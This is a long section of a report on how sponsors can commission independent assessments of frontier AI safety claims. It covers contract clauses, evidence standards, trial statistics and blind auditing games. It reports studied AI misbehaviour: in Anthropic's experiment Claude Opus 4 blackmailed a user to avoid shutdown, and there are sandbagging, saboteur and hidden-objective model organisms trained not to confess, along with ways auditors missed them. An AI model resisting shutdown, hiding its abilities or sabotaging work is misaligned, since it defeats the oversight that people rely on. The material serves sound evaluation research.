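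Freedman's worry about rubber-stamping applies mostly to the next contract, so the sponsor should settle that contract before the team reports. A useful measure of an evaluator's independence is how many months it could keep operating if its largest client or donor left. A team with two years of reserves can risk angering a developer more easily than one with two months. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* mentions a possible rule that evaluators embedded at one developer may not work at another, which would make evaluators that live on fees more dependent on a single client. If a developer wants exclusivity to protect its secrets, it should commit to a longer contract in return.

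The invented developer Harrow AI could add these clauses to its mandate:

11. Fee. Before the team reads any evidence, the committee will pay the whole flat fee into an account that Harrow doesn't control. No part of it depends on the findings.
12. Renewal. The committee will fund the same team, with the same access, for Harrow's next two risk reports. It may end this commitment only if the arbitrator finds misconduct or serious incompetence.
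13. Employees. Harrow will not punish anyone for speaking to the team under clause 4. If an employee alleges retaliation, the arbitrator will review Harrow's reasons and evidence before any dismissal takes effect.
14. Legal protection. Harrow will not sue team members or suspend their accounts for good-faith work under this mandate, and will pay their legal costs if a third party sues. Deliberate leaks are not covered.
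15. Cooling-off. Nobody who has worked for Harrow in the past two years may join the team. For one year after the report, members may not work for Harrow, and Harrow may not buy their employer.

### Signs that pressure is working

In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a sign of pressure. In AI, the equivalent would be a run of assessments that each place a model just below the threshold at which the developer would have to act. Such a cluster proves little by itself, because developers may really be keeping their models below the threshold. The Gujarat researchers ruled out innocent explanations only by taking the readings again, so a sponsor that sees such a cluster should ask a second team to repeat some of the tests.

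A fee or timetable that couldn't cover the work described in the report is another warning sign. So is a draft that becomes milder without new evidence. The sponsor can check for this if the team keeps its drafts and records the reason for each change. The sponsor should also compare the assessor's verdicts on the assessor's major clients with its verdicts on other developers. Differences between the models may explain why the verdicts differ, but the assessor should be able to say what those differences are.

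Some signs take several years to appear. If developers renew 90% of contracts after favourable reports and 40% after dissents, evaluators will notice, whatever reasons the developers give for each decision. A regulator or industry fund could publish these rates. At a single developer, the team can count how many employees approach it each month. A sudden drop after a dismissal or a new confidentiality rule suggests that staff are afraid to talk, and the team should report the drop as a limit on what it could learn.

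## Setting evidence standards before the work begins

The sponsor should have the developer and the assessment team agree in writing on what will count as evidence before any testing starts. When the team publishes an alarming transcript, the developer can object that one transcript proves nothing, and when the developer reports thousands of clean tests, the team can object that nobody looked hard enough. Either objection may be right, but if the two sides choose their standards after seeing the results, each will tend to ask more of the evidence it dislikes.

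*Keep your enemies close*, a paper on behavioural science, argues that researchers can pick definitions that protect their favoured theories from rejection, and that rival claims can then stand unresolved for decades. In AI, people have demanded stronger proof for both alarming and reassuring evidence. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming in July 2025 because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took this as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines. Reassuring evidence is often no better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials.

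Writing the plan down first is called preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as best practice. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It says evaluators should write, review and approve their experiment plans, and even draft reports, before they start work on the model.

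### Who has to prove what

The developer makes the claim and holds most of the records, so it should have to show that its evidence establishes the claim. The team should have to show that its objection matters by naming the step in the developer's argument that fails and saying how the conclusion would change. This rules out routine objections, such as calling every survey too small. If the team also says that the claim is false, it needs its own evidence.

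The more harm a wrong claim would cause, the more evidence the developer should have to provide. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much checking a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough, and they may not even have defined the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the argument under review had no formal definition of severe harm, where the reviewers expected something like the injury scales used for cars.

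Kaur gives a rule for turning severity into a standard of proof. Let L be how many times worse it is to rely on a wrong claim than to delay a model needlessly. The sponsor should accept the claim only if

odds that the claim is wrong, after the evidence ≤ 1 ÷ L

If a mistake is 10 times worse than a delay, the sponsor can accept the claim once the chance that it is wrong is below about 9%. If a mistake is 100 times worse, the limit is about 1%. Silence from team B in the opening section lowers the chance that a claim is wrong from 10% to 4.5%, which is low enough in the first case but far too high in the second. There, the sponsor would need a team that misses fewer wrong claims, or more evidence from the developer.

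No evidence can satisfy the rule if the harm is unlimited. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The team would then have to dissent from every claim about every model. In practice, someone has to set an acceptable probability over a stated period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in American aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI developer's board is a poor substitute for a regulator, but it is better than leaving the figure to the staff who wrote the claim.

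The sponsor also has to say whether the claim concerns a model's total risk or only the risk it adds to what already exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from OpenAI's safety framework under which OpenAI considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A developer can defend that choice, since withholding one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available. But a team that measures total risk while the developer measures added risk will dissent for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

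### What would change each side's mind

The team's members have already noted privately what evidence would change their minds. The team and the developer should now agree on this openly, with the developer naming a result that would make it withdraw its claim and the team naming one that would make it withdraw its objection. The planned tests must be able to produce these results, which can partly be checked by calculation.

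#### What a clean run shows

If testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or higher would produce a clean run at most about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A shortcut for this bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. The testers can't say that the rate is zero or even close to it. A failure rate of 0.5% would produce a clean run about 22% of the time, and a model with that rate would fail about 5,000 times in a million uses.

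Rarer failures need far more trials. The last column uses Kaur's figures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to bound the rate at this level with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, enough to provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Kaur works at a security company's research lab and published the paper alone, but the mathematics is elementary and the basic result dates from 1983. For the rarest harms, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. If a sponsor requires 300,000 clean trials from a developer that can run only 10,000, the developer can't meet the standard, and a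 team applying it will dissent whether or not the developer's claim is right.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely. If the 300 prompts came from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template were only weakly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they would provide about as much evidence as 88 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate would then be about 3.4% instead of 1%.

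The two sides should also agree on what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

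Finally, a test that finds no problems is evidence only about the kinds of situations the testers tried. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Before testing, the developer should explain why its test conditions resemble the conditions in the claim, and the team should say whether it accepts the explanation.

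#### Why a striking transcript needs its denominator

If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, a team that makes 30,000 attempts will see three failures on average and has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the team publishes only the transcript of one failure, readers can't tell whether it came from 30,000 attempts or from 30.

A single failure can support or weaken a developer's safety claim, depending on the failure rate claimed and the number of attempts. One failure in 30,000 independent attempts implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1 in 6,300. That result supports a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if the transcript of the failure is alarming. It is only weak evidence against a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, because 30,000 attempts would produce at least one failure about 26% of the time even at exactly that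 rate. Three failures would be strong evidence against that claim, because three or more would occur less than 0.4% of the time.

The blackmail experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 shows why a result should be reported with the number of attempts behind it. Researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer reported that most of the coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, said that when the model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers rewrote the scenario to close it off. He defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a fair purpose, but readers can infer little from the result about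 how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

A team should publish, with each failure, the number of attempts, how it chose those attempts and how many times it changed the set-up. A low failure rate can still matter, because a failure that happens once in 30,000 attempts would happen about 33 times in a million uses. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm.

#### When one example is enough

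One example disproves a claim that something cannot happen. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a certain kind of attack, and the team shows it doing so, earlier failed attempts are irrelevant. The only serious question is whether the demonstration was genuine. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure would wrongly report the ability in 1% of cases where the model lacked it, a reproduced demonstration multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100.

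Most developers' claims mix the two types. "The risk is very low" is a claim about a rate, but it often rests on a premise such as "the model can't do this without help". Before testing starts, the two sides should mark which premises are claims of impossibility. Otherwise, after a demonstration, the developer will be tempted to say that "can't" meant "can't reliably". For example, the blackmail result refutes the claim that Claude Opus 4 would never blackmail anyone, but not the claim that it would do so very rarely.

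### Adversarial collaboration

Psychologists use adversarial collaboration to get opponents to agree on tests in advance. According to Academica's *Adversarial collaborations*, Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman developed the method to escape "angry science", the cycle of critiques, replies and rejoinders. The opponents design a study together, usually with a neutral arbiter who referees disagreements and collects the data.

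*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an early example. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people often judge a woman more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is logically impossible. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if people were asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities, and that some participants had misread the word "and". He proposed two clearer phrases. Kahneman agreed with his prediction for one and disagreed for the other, and Barbara Mellers ran the experiment as arbiter. Asking about numbers alone did not remove the error, whichever phrase was used. The error disappeared with Hertwig's phrases once the experimenters removed some filler questions, but he and Kahneman interpreted the findings differently.

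A much larger recent case tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, while integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system work as a whole. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) lists the protocol that supporters of both theories agreed to and published in 2023, with contrasting predictions for the same brain recordings. In the results, released in 2025, each theory failed some of its own predictions. Neither side gave up its theory, but readers could see which predictions had failed because nobody could rewrite them.

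Adversarial collaborations seem more likely to improve understanding of a problem than to produce a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) found that this was the most common outcome among scholars who had completed one. The study did not include scholars whose collaborations had collapsed, so the method probably works less well than it suggests. Kahneman opened his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* with the remark that "People don't change their minds."

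#### The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at about 20%. The sceptical group, mainly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at about 0.12%. The participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most.

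Neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers estimated that answering one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were closer on the broader, longer-term question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, whether through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, since the exercise had supplied plenty of both.

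A worried researcher and a confident developer are much more likely to agree on a test for a narrow claim, such as whether a model can complete a given task, than on a test for catastrophic risk in general. If the test produces the result they agreed would count against a claim or an objection, the sponsor should treat it as withdrawn, even if the person who made it still believes it. That person can add a statement to the report. Kahneman described opponents writing up their results "in two voices" in an interview with Big Think.

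### How hard the team must look

How much a failed search proves depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some agentic tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than its later users will.

No amount of effort settles the matter completely, so the two sides need a written stopping point. The best way to set one is to try the procedure on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a testing campaign detects the ability 90% of the time on that model and wrongly reports it 10% of the time on a model that lacks it. A campaign would then find nothing 10% of the time on a model with the ability and 90% of the time on a model without it. If one campaign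 against the model under assessment finds nothing, the odds that it has the ability fall by a factor of nine (90% ÷ 10%). If the rate of wrong reports were 85%, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5 (15% ÷ 10%). Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such comparison models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

Even with a positive control, the real result can be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and an ability is harder to draw out of a model that hides it on purpose than out of a comparison model that doesn't. The sponsor can allow for this with a safety margin. The EU's code of practice asks developers to leave one between the measured risk and the acceptable limit, partly because evaluations may draw out too little.

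The International Network's guidance adds some practical rules. It covers automated tests and leaves out adversarial ones, but most of the rules carry over.

- Testers should divide their test items into a handful for exploration, about 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final measurement.
- They should not look at the final set while they are still making improvements. The Network calls the failure to keep the sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.
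- They should record every setting they tried, including those they dropped, and whether the model's safeguards were on.
- They should check that the copy of the model they were given performs about as well as the developer's published scores, since a badly configured copy can make a model look less capable than it is.

These rules protect the developer as well as the team. If testers keep adjusting prompts until a failure appears and then measure the failure rate on the same items, they will overstate how often the model fails.

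### What counts as replication

Developers often respond to a finding by saying they could not reproduce it. This may mean nothing when the failure is rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a developer that repeats the test 100 times will see no failure 99% of the time. The sponsor should therefore require a replication to use at least as many attempts as the original search. Even then, the developer will sometimes see no failures by chance, so both sides should compare the failure rates they found and combine their results.

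The standard should also specify what the second group may share with the first. Kaur would count a new trial only when someone reruns the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. By this rule, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Getting the same result from the same script shows that the first result was not a recording error. Getting a similar result from a test the second group designed itself shows much more, because a flaw in the original test would not carry over.

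The developer must keep the exact version of the model that the team tested, or disputes about the team's findings can become impossible to settle. The team should keep complete logs of its inputs and the model's outputs, along with the settings and code it used. If another AI model graded the answers, people should check a sample of its grades. For documents and records, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that reviewers verify selected pieces of evidence. The team can choose these at random so that the developer can't prepare only the strongest.

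### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Both sides will rely on some evidence they can't publish. The simplest rule is to weigh it by who has examined it, whichever side it favours. Evidence that the team has examined can count in full towards its verdict, even if the public never sees it. If only an agreed third party has examined it, the team can rely on that person's account and should say so. A developer's statement that no outsider has checked should count only as a claim. Anthropic, for example, revised its first answer about pressure on its models' chain of thought after METR asked for details. An unnamed employee's account that the team has not been able to verify should also count only as a claim.

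If the developer withholds all evidence, the refusal is still only weak evidence about the model. EvalEval, which publishes summaries of AI evaluations, similarly advises its readers to treat missing information as a finding but not to treat a missing value as a low score.

The team can usually describe its process openly even when it can't publish the evidence. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting who the auditors are, the audit's scope and method, the resources and access the auditors had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

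### Grading the evidence

A team that has to judge dozens of claims needs shared terms for how well each is supported. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report published in July, proposes six grades. The table gives invented examples about Harrow AI's model H3.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable evidence supports it | Logs show how many research tasks H3 carried out in January |
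| Tested | A test, simulation, pilot, audit or independent review supports it | Three testing campaigns failed to get H3 to complete a sabotage exercise |
| Inferred | It follows from similar cases or expert judgement, without a direct test | The previous model lacked this skill, so H3 probably does too |
| Asserted | Someone has stated it without enough evidence | An executive says that no employee has seen H3 tamper with code |
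| Contradicted | Evidence counts against it | Harrow says staff review all of H3's changes, but the records show reviews of only 70% |
| Unknown | The evidence is unavailable, inaccessible or withheld | Harrow will not describe the model's architecture |

Janssen argues that a board should not rely on a claim that is merely asserted. If a plan rests on a contradicted claim, the board should redesign the plan, reject it, or explicitly accept the risk. Janssen also gives each assumption a falsification condition, an observable event that would show it to be false. The sponsor can use these conditions to record what would make each side withdraw its claim.

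Janssen designed the scale for company boards approving AI strategies, not for assessing frontier models, and says that it has not been validated. He also warns against reading the grades as probabilities. A claim can be graded "tested" after 20 prompts or 30,000, so the team should always give the number of trials beside the grade. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A claim about sabotage in real use might deserve "inferred" at best if it rests on a multiple-choice test.

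Nobody knows yet whether two reviewers would give the same claim the same grade. A team can find out with little effort by having two members grade every claim separately before they discuss any. If they often disagree, the definitions need more work before the sponsor relies on the grades.

Grades measure how well a claim is supported, not how much it matters if the claim is wrong. METR rates the severity of its objections separately, which is good practice for the written dissent.

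### Findings nobody planned for

A fair objection to preregistration is that the most important findings are often surprises. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities and behaviour only after a system's release. A team that tests only what both sides listed in advance will miss whatever neither side thought of. A developer could also exploit a fixed list by preparing the model for the listed tests or dismissing any finding that wasn't on it.

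The team should report unplanned findings under a separate heading. It can look for them in the time that the mandate reserves for open-ended work, by reading transcripts for behaviour that the scores don't capture. These findings need a different standard of evidence, because a team that checks enough behaviours will find something odd by chance. If it checks 100 unrelated behaviours, and each has a 1% chance of looking alarming by accident, it has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. So when an unplanned finding is about a rate, the team should write down a prediction and then test it on fresh data. When the finding is a demonstration that refutes a claim of impossibility, the team only needs to replicate it. If the possible harm is serious and near, the team should tell the sponsor immediately and confirm the finding afterwards.

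The team can publish the standards without publishing the test items. The developer can know how many trials the team will run and what result would count against it without seeing the prompts.

### Evidence standards for the Harrow mandate

Harrow claimed that there is less than a 1% chance of H3 covertly damaging Harrow's safety research within six months without anyone noticing for 14 days. Suppose H3 will carry out 200,000 research tasks in that time, with the same chance of undetected damage in each. The claim then allows undetected damage in about 1 in 20 million tasks, and Harrow would need about 60 million clean trials to show that by testing alone. Harrow instead argues that H3 lacks the skill to do such damage undetected. The team can test that claim, and one reproduced demonstration could refute it. The two sides add these clauses to the mandate.

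16. Burden of proof. Harrow must show that its evidence establishes the claim. The team must tie each objection to a step in Harrow's argument. The committee will restrict H3 if it judges the chance that the claim is wrong to be above 5%.
17. Withdrawal. Harrow will withdraw the claim if H3 completes an agreed sabotage exercise in a sealed test environment without reviewers noticing within 14 days, and a second group reproduces the result. The team will withdraw its objection that Harrow tested H3 too weakly if three separate campaigns all fail under clause 18.
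18. Elicitation. The team's procedure must first succeed in at least 8 of 10 campaigns on a comparison model known to have the skill. If H3 had the skill and were as easy to test, three campaigns would all miss it only about 0.8% of the time.
19. Replication. Anyone who disputes a finding must use the same version of H3 and at least as many attempts as the team did. Both sides will publish their numbers of attempts and failures.
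20. Confidential evidence. The team will grade a claim that it could not check as asserted, and one whose evidence Harrow withheld as unknown. The same grades apply to evidence offered against Harrow.
21. Unplanned findings. The team will report these separately and say how it came across them. Harrow may not dismiss a finding because it was not on the agreed list.
22. Changes. Both sides may amend these standards until they see the first results. After that, only the arbitrator may approve a change, and the team will publish the old wording beside the new.

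## Testing the team on cases whose answer is known

A sponsor can choose a balanced team, protect its pay and agree on evidence standards without learning whether the team's verdicts follow the evidence. The sponsor can test this directly by giving the team cases whose answer is already known, some with a planted flaw and others sound, without saying which are which. The team's catch rate is the share of flawed cases on which it dissents, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases on which it dissents. Dividing the catch rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of the team's dissents. The earlier examples used invented figures for this ratio.

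The cases can be models or written safety arguments, though nearly all the evidence so far concerns models. Researchers train an ordinary model until it shows a chosen bad behaviour, and call the result a model organism. In a blind auditing game, they give it to a team that doesn't know which behaviour they chose.

### What the auditing games found

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing the automated graders that score models' answers during training. Four separate teams with different levels of access then looked for the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the teams weren't also given a model without a hidden objective, so the exercise can't show what they would have reported about one.

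Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, using an AI agent in place of human auditors. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. This is a generous rule, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. All 56 models were flawed, so this test doesn't give a false-alarm rate either.

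The UK's AI Security Institute included sound models when it tested whether a team could detect sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice game and a harder final game, each with two sandbagging models and three sound ones, all prepared by a red team. In the final game, the red team gave two of the sound models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to prompt false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then estimated the chance that each model was sandbagging.

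*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of the audit that it runs on its own models before release. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

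| Game | Access and time | Flawed models caught | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Differed between teams | 3 of 4 teams found the flaw | None in the game |
| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | Prompting and transcripts; 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | Also the models' internal activity; 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | Also training the models; 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
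| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated audit, then one expert for two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | AI agent | 35.5% of runs | None in the test |
| The same, with the most useful extra tool | AI agent | 58.0% of runs | None in the test |

In the first phase of the final sandbagging game, the blue team flagged every sound model and only one of the two flawed ones, so a flag was, if anything, a sign that a model was sound. The flawed model it missed, Cedar, was a sandbagger that the team called "the only model that should be deployed". Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and a single team are too few to estimate detection rates. But the game shows that a skilled team acting in good faith can produce dissents that don't help distinguish flawed models from sound ones.

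In one false alarm, the blue team put the chance that a sound model called Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Yew was a copy of a small public model, Llama 3.1 8B, with padding that made it look larger. The team had Llama 3.1 8B as a reference that it knew to be sound, but it expected Yew to be more capable than the reference and mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for concealment.

#### Access, time and skill

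In the second phase the blue team could train each model on one correct answer and see whether its scores jumped. This raised the team's estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%, and lowered its estimate for one sound model from 91% to 49%. But its estimate for the other sandbagger, which it had correctly flagged earlier, also fell from 93% to 49%. Another sound model improved by ten points and stayed under suspicion. The new access gave the team better evidence, but the team still misjudged three of the five models.

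Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools don't always help. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Other tools produced informative output that the agent ignored or misread. A sponsor should therefore test the team with the tools the team will use in the real assessment.

The blue team also ran out of time. It never trained Yew, and it never tried its most useful method on tasks that involve tools, the only ones on which the second sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis suggests that it would probably have judged both models correctly if it had. A team with ten weeks for the real assessment may do better than one that has to judge five models in about two weeks of work, and a sponsor should allow for this when reading the scores.

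Bowman's result is the best evidence that skill matters. The automated agent labelled individual conversations correctly, but its summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs because the warnings disappeared when it averaged over thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This was close to a best case, however, because the saboteurs weren't trying to hide, Bowman knew Anthropic's models well, and the company was testing its own audit.

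### Building fair cases

The sponsor first needs to check that the planted flaws are really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If the same share of a sponsor's 20 flawed cases were genuine, about 11 would have real flaws, and a team that caught all of them would appear to have caught only 55%.

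The sound cases need as much care as the flawed ones. In Anthropic's game, the two benign models misbehaved more often than the company's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say that with controls as well behaved as the released models, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. Sponsors who used such controls would have credited the automated agent with an ability it lacked. Each flawed model should therefore have a sound twin with a similar history. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) used this paired design, mostly on small image models. Using one family of methods, its auditors identified the bad twin every time, but only with hints from the people who had planted the flaw.

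The sponsor should also make sure that planting the flaw hasn't left other signs of which model was altered. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give an automated judge reasoning written by the altered model and by the original, and ask which is which. If the judge does much better than chance, a team could spot the altered model without finding its flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace also check that the altered model still knows as much and converses as well as the original.

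#### Planting flaws in safety arguments

An assessment team mostly examines arguments, so at least some of its test cases should be documents. A sponsor can take a real safety case and alter one step, for example by swapping a test result, omitting a route to harm or replacing a large sample with a small one. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts weaknesses found in published safety arguments from other fields into seven broad categories, which could serve as a list of flaws to plant.

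Software engineers have run tests of this kind on written security requirements. In *An Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2019), researchers planted 13 defects in a specification, had three independent researchers check that they were representative, and asked students to find them. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) compared two ways of reading such documents. Inspectors using one method found 60% of the defects, and those using the other found 40%. The gap was widest for omissions, at 92% and 32%. The researchers had designed the higher-scoring method themselves, and the task was much simpler than reviewing a safety case, but the result suggests planting omissions as well as errors, and recording which kinds the team misses.

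Sound arguments are harder to supply than sound models, because almost every safety case has some real weakness. The sponsor can have independent experts vet each argument, and count a false alarm only when the team rejects the conclusion or the support for it, not when it makes lesser criticisms. If the team finds a serious flaw that nobody planted, the experts should move that case to the flawed group. They should decide this without knowing whether it would help the team's score.

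It also helps to split the team in two and give one half the argument with the planted change and the other half the same argument without it. If both halves object equally often and for the same reasons, their objections don't depend on the change.

#### Scoring

The blue team in the sandbagging game could win only by putting at least 90% on every sandbagger and at most 50% on every sound model. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet this rule. A sponsor can avoid the problem by using the Brier score, which penalises each estimate by the square of its distance from the truth. Suppose a reviewer thinks a case is 70% likely to be flawed. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 95%, it is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports the probability she believes.

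The sponsor shouldn't reveal how many cases are flawed, or a team that has found that many will stop looking. Even then, members who know they are taking a test will expect more flaws than usual, which may raise both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate.

### What forty cases can show

Suppose the committee at Harrow AI gives its team 20 flawed cases and 20 sound ones. The team dissents from 12 of the flawed cases and 1 of the sound ones, so its catch rate is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 5% and its likelihood ratio is 12. Team B in the opening section had the same rates, and its dissent raised the chance that a claim was wrong from 10% to 57%.

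Forty cases can't establish those rates with much precision. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, and for the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 25%. A standard approximation gives an interval for the ratio:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/1 − 1/20) ≈ 0.99

interval = 12 × e^(±1.96 × 0.99), or about 1.7 to 84

At the bottom of this interval, a dissent raises the chance that a claim is wrong from 10% to only 16%, and at the top, to 90%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the term 1/1, which reflects the team's single false alarm. With two false alarms, the estimated ratio would have been 6, and with none, it would have been infinite.

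More sound cases therefore help much more than additional flawed ones. The table assumes that the team keeps the same two rates.

| Flawed cases | Sound cases | 95% interval for the ratio | Chance that a claim is wrong after a dissent, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.7 to 84 | 16% to 90% |
| 100 | 20 | 1.8 to 82 | 16% to 90% |
| 20 | 100 | 4.8 to 30 | 35% to 77% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 to 29 | 36% to 76% |
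| 200 | 200 | 6.5 to 22 | 42% to 71% |

Adding 80 flawed cases to the original 40 hardly changes the interval, while adding 80 sound ones narrows it considerably. But a sponsor that relies on the team's silence needs to know how many flaws the team misses, which it can measure only with flawed cases.

The time required limits all of this. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team had 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, forty models would take Harrow's five-person team more than six of its ten weeks. Single steps of a safety argument are quicker to judge, so a test made of them could include many more cases. An evaluation organisation could also add a few cases to each assessment and publish the running total, though the total would describe its current team only if its staff and methods stayed much the same.

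A small test is still useful for catching bad teams. If a team flags 15 of 20 sound cases, its false-alarm rate is at least about 50%, so its likelihood ratio can't be much above 2 however many flaws it catches.

### What planted flaws cannot show about natural ones

A team's catch rate on planted flaws depends on the method used to plant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it from the models' internal activity. Success varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, and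 usually harder still when a model had learned them by copying another model.

Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar pattern. With the most useful tool, their agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it. The same tool gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing.

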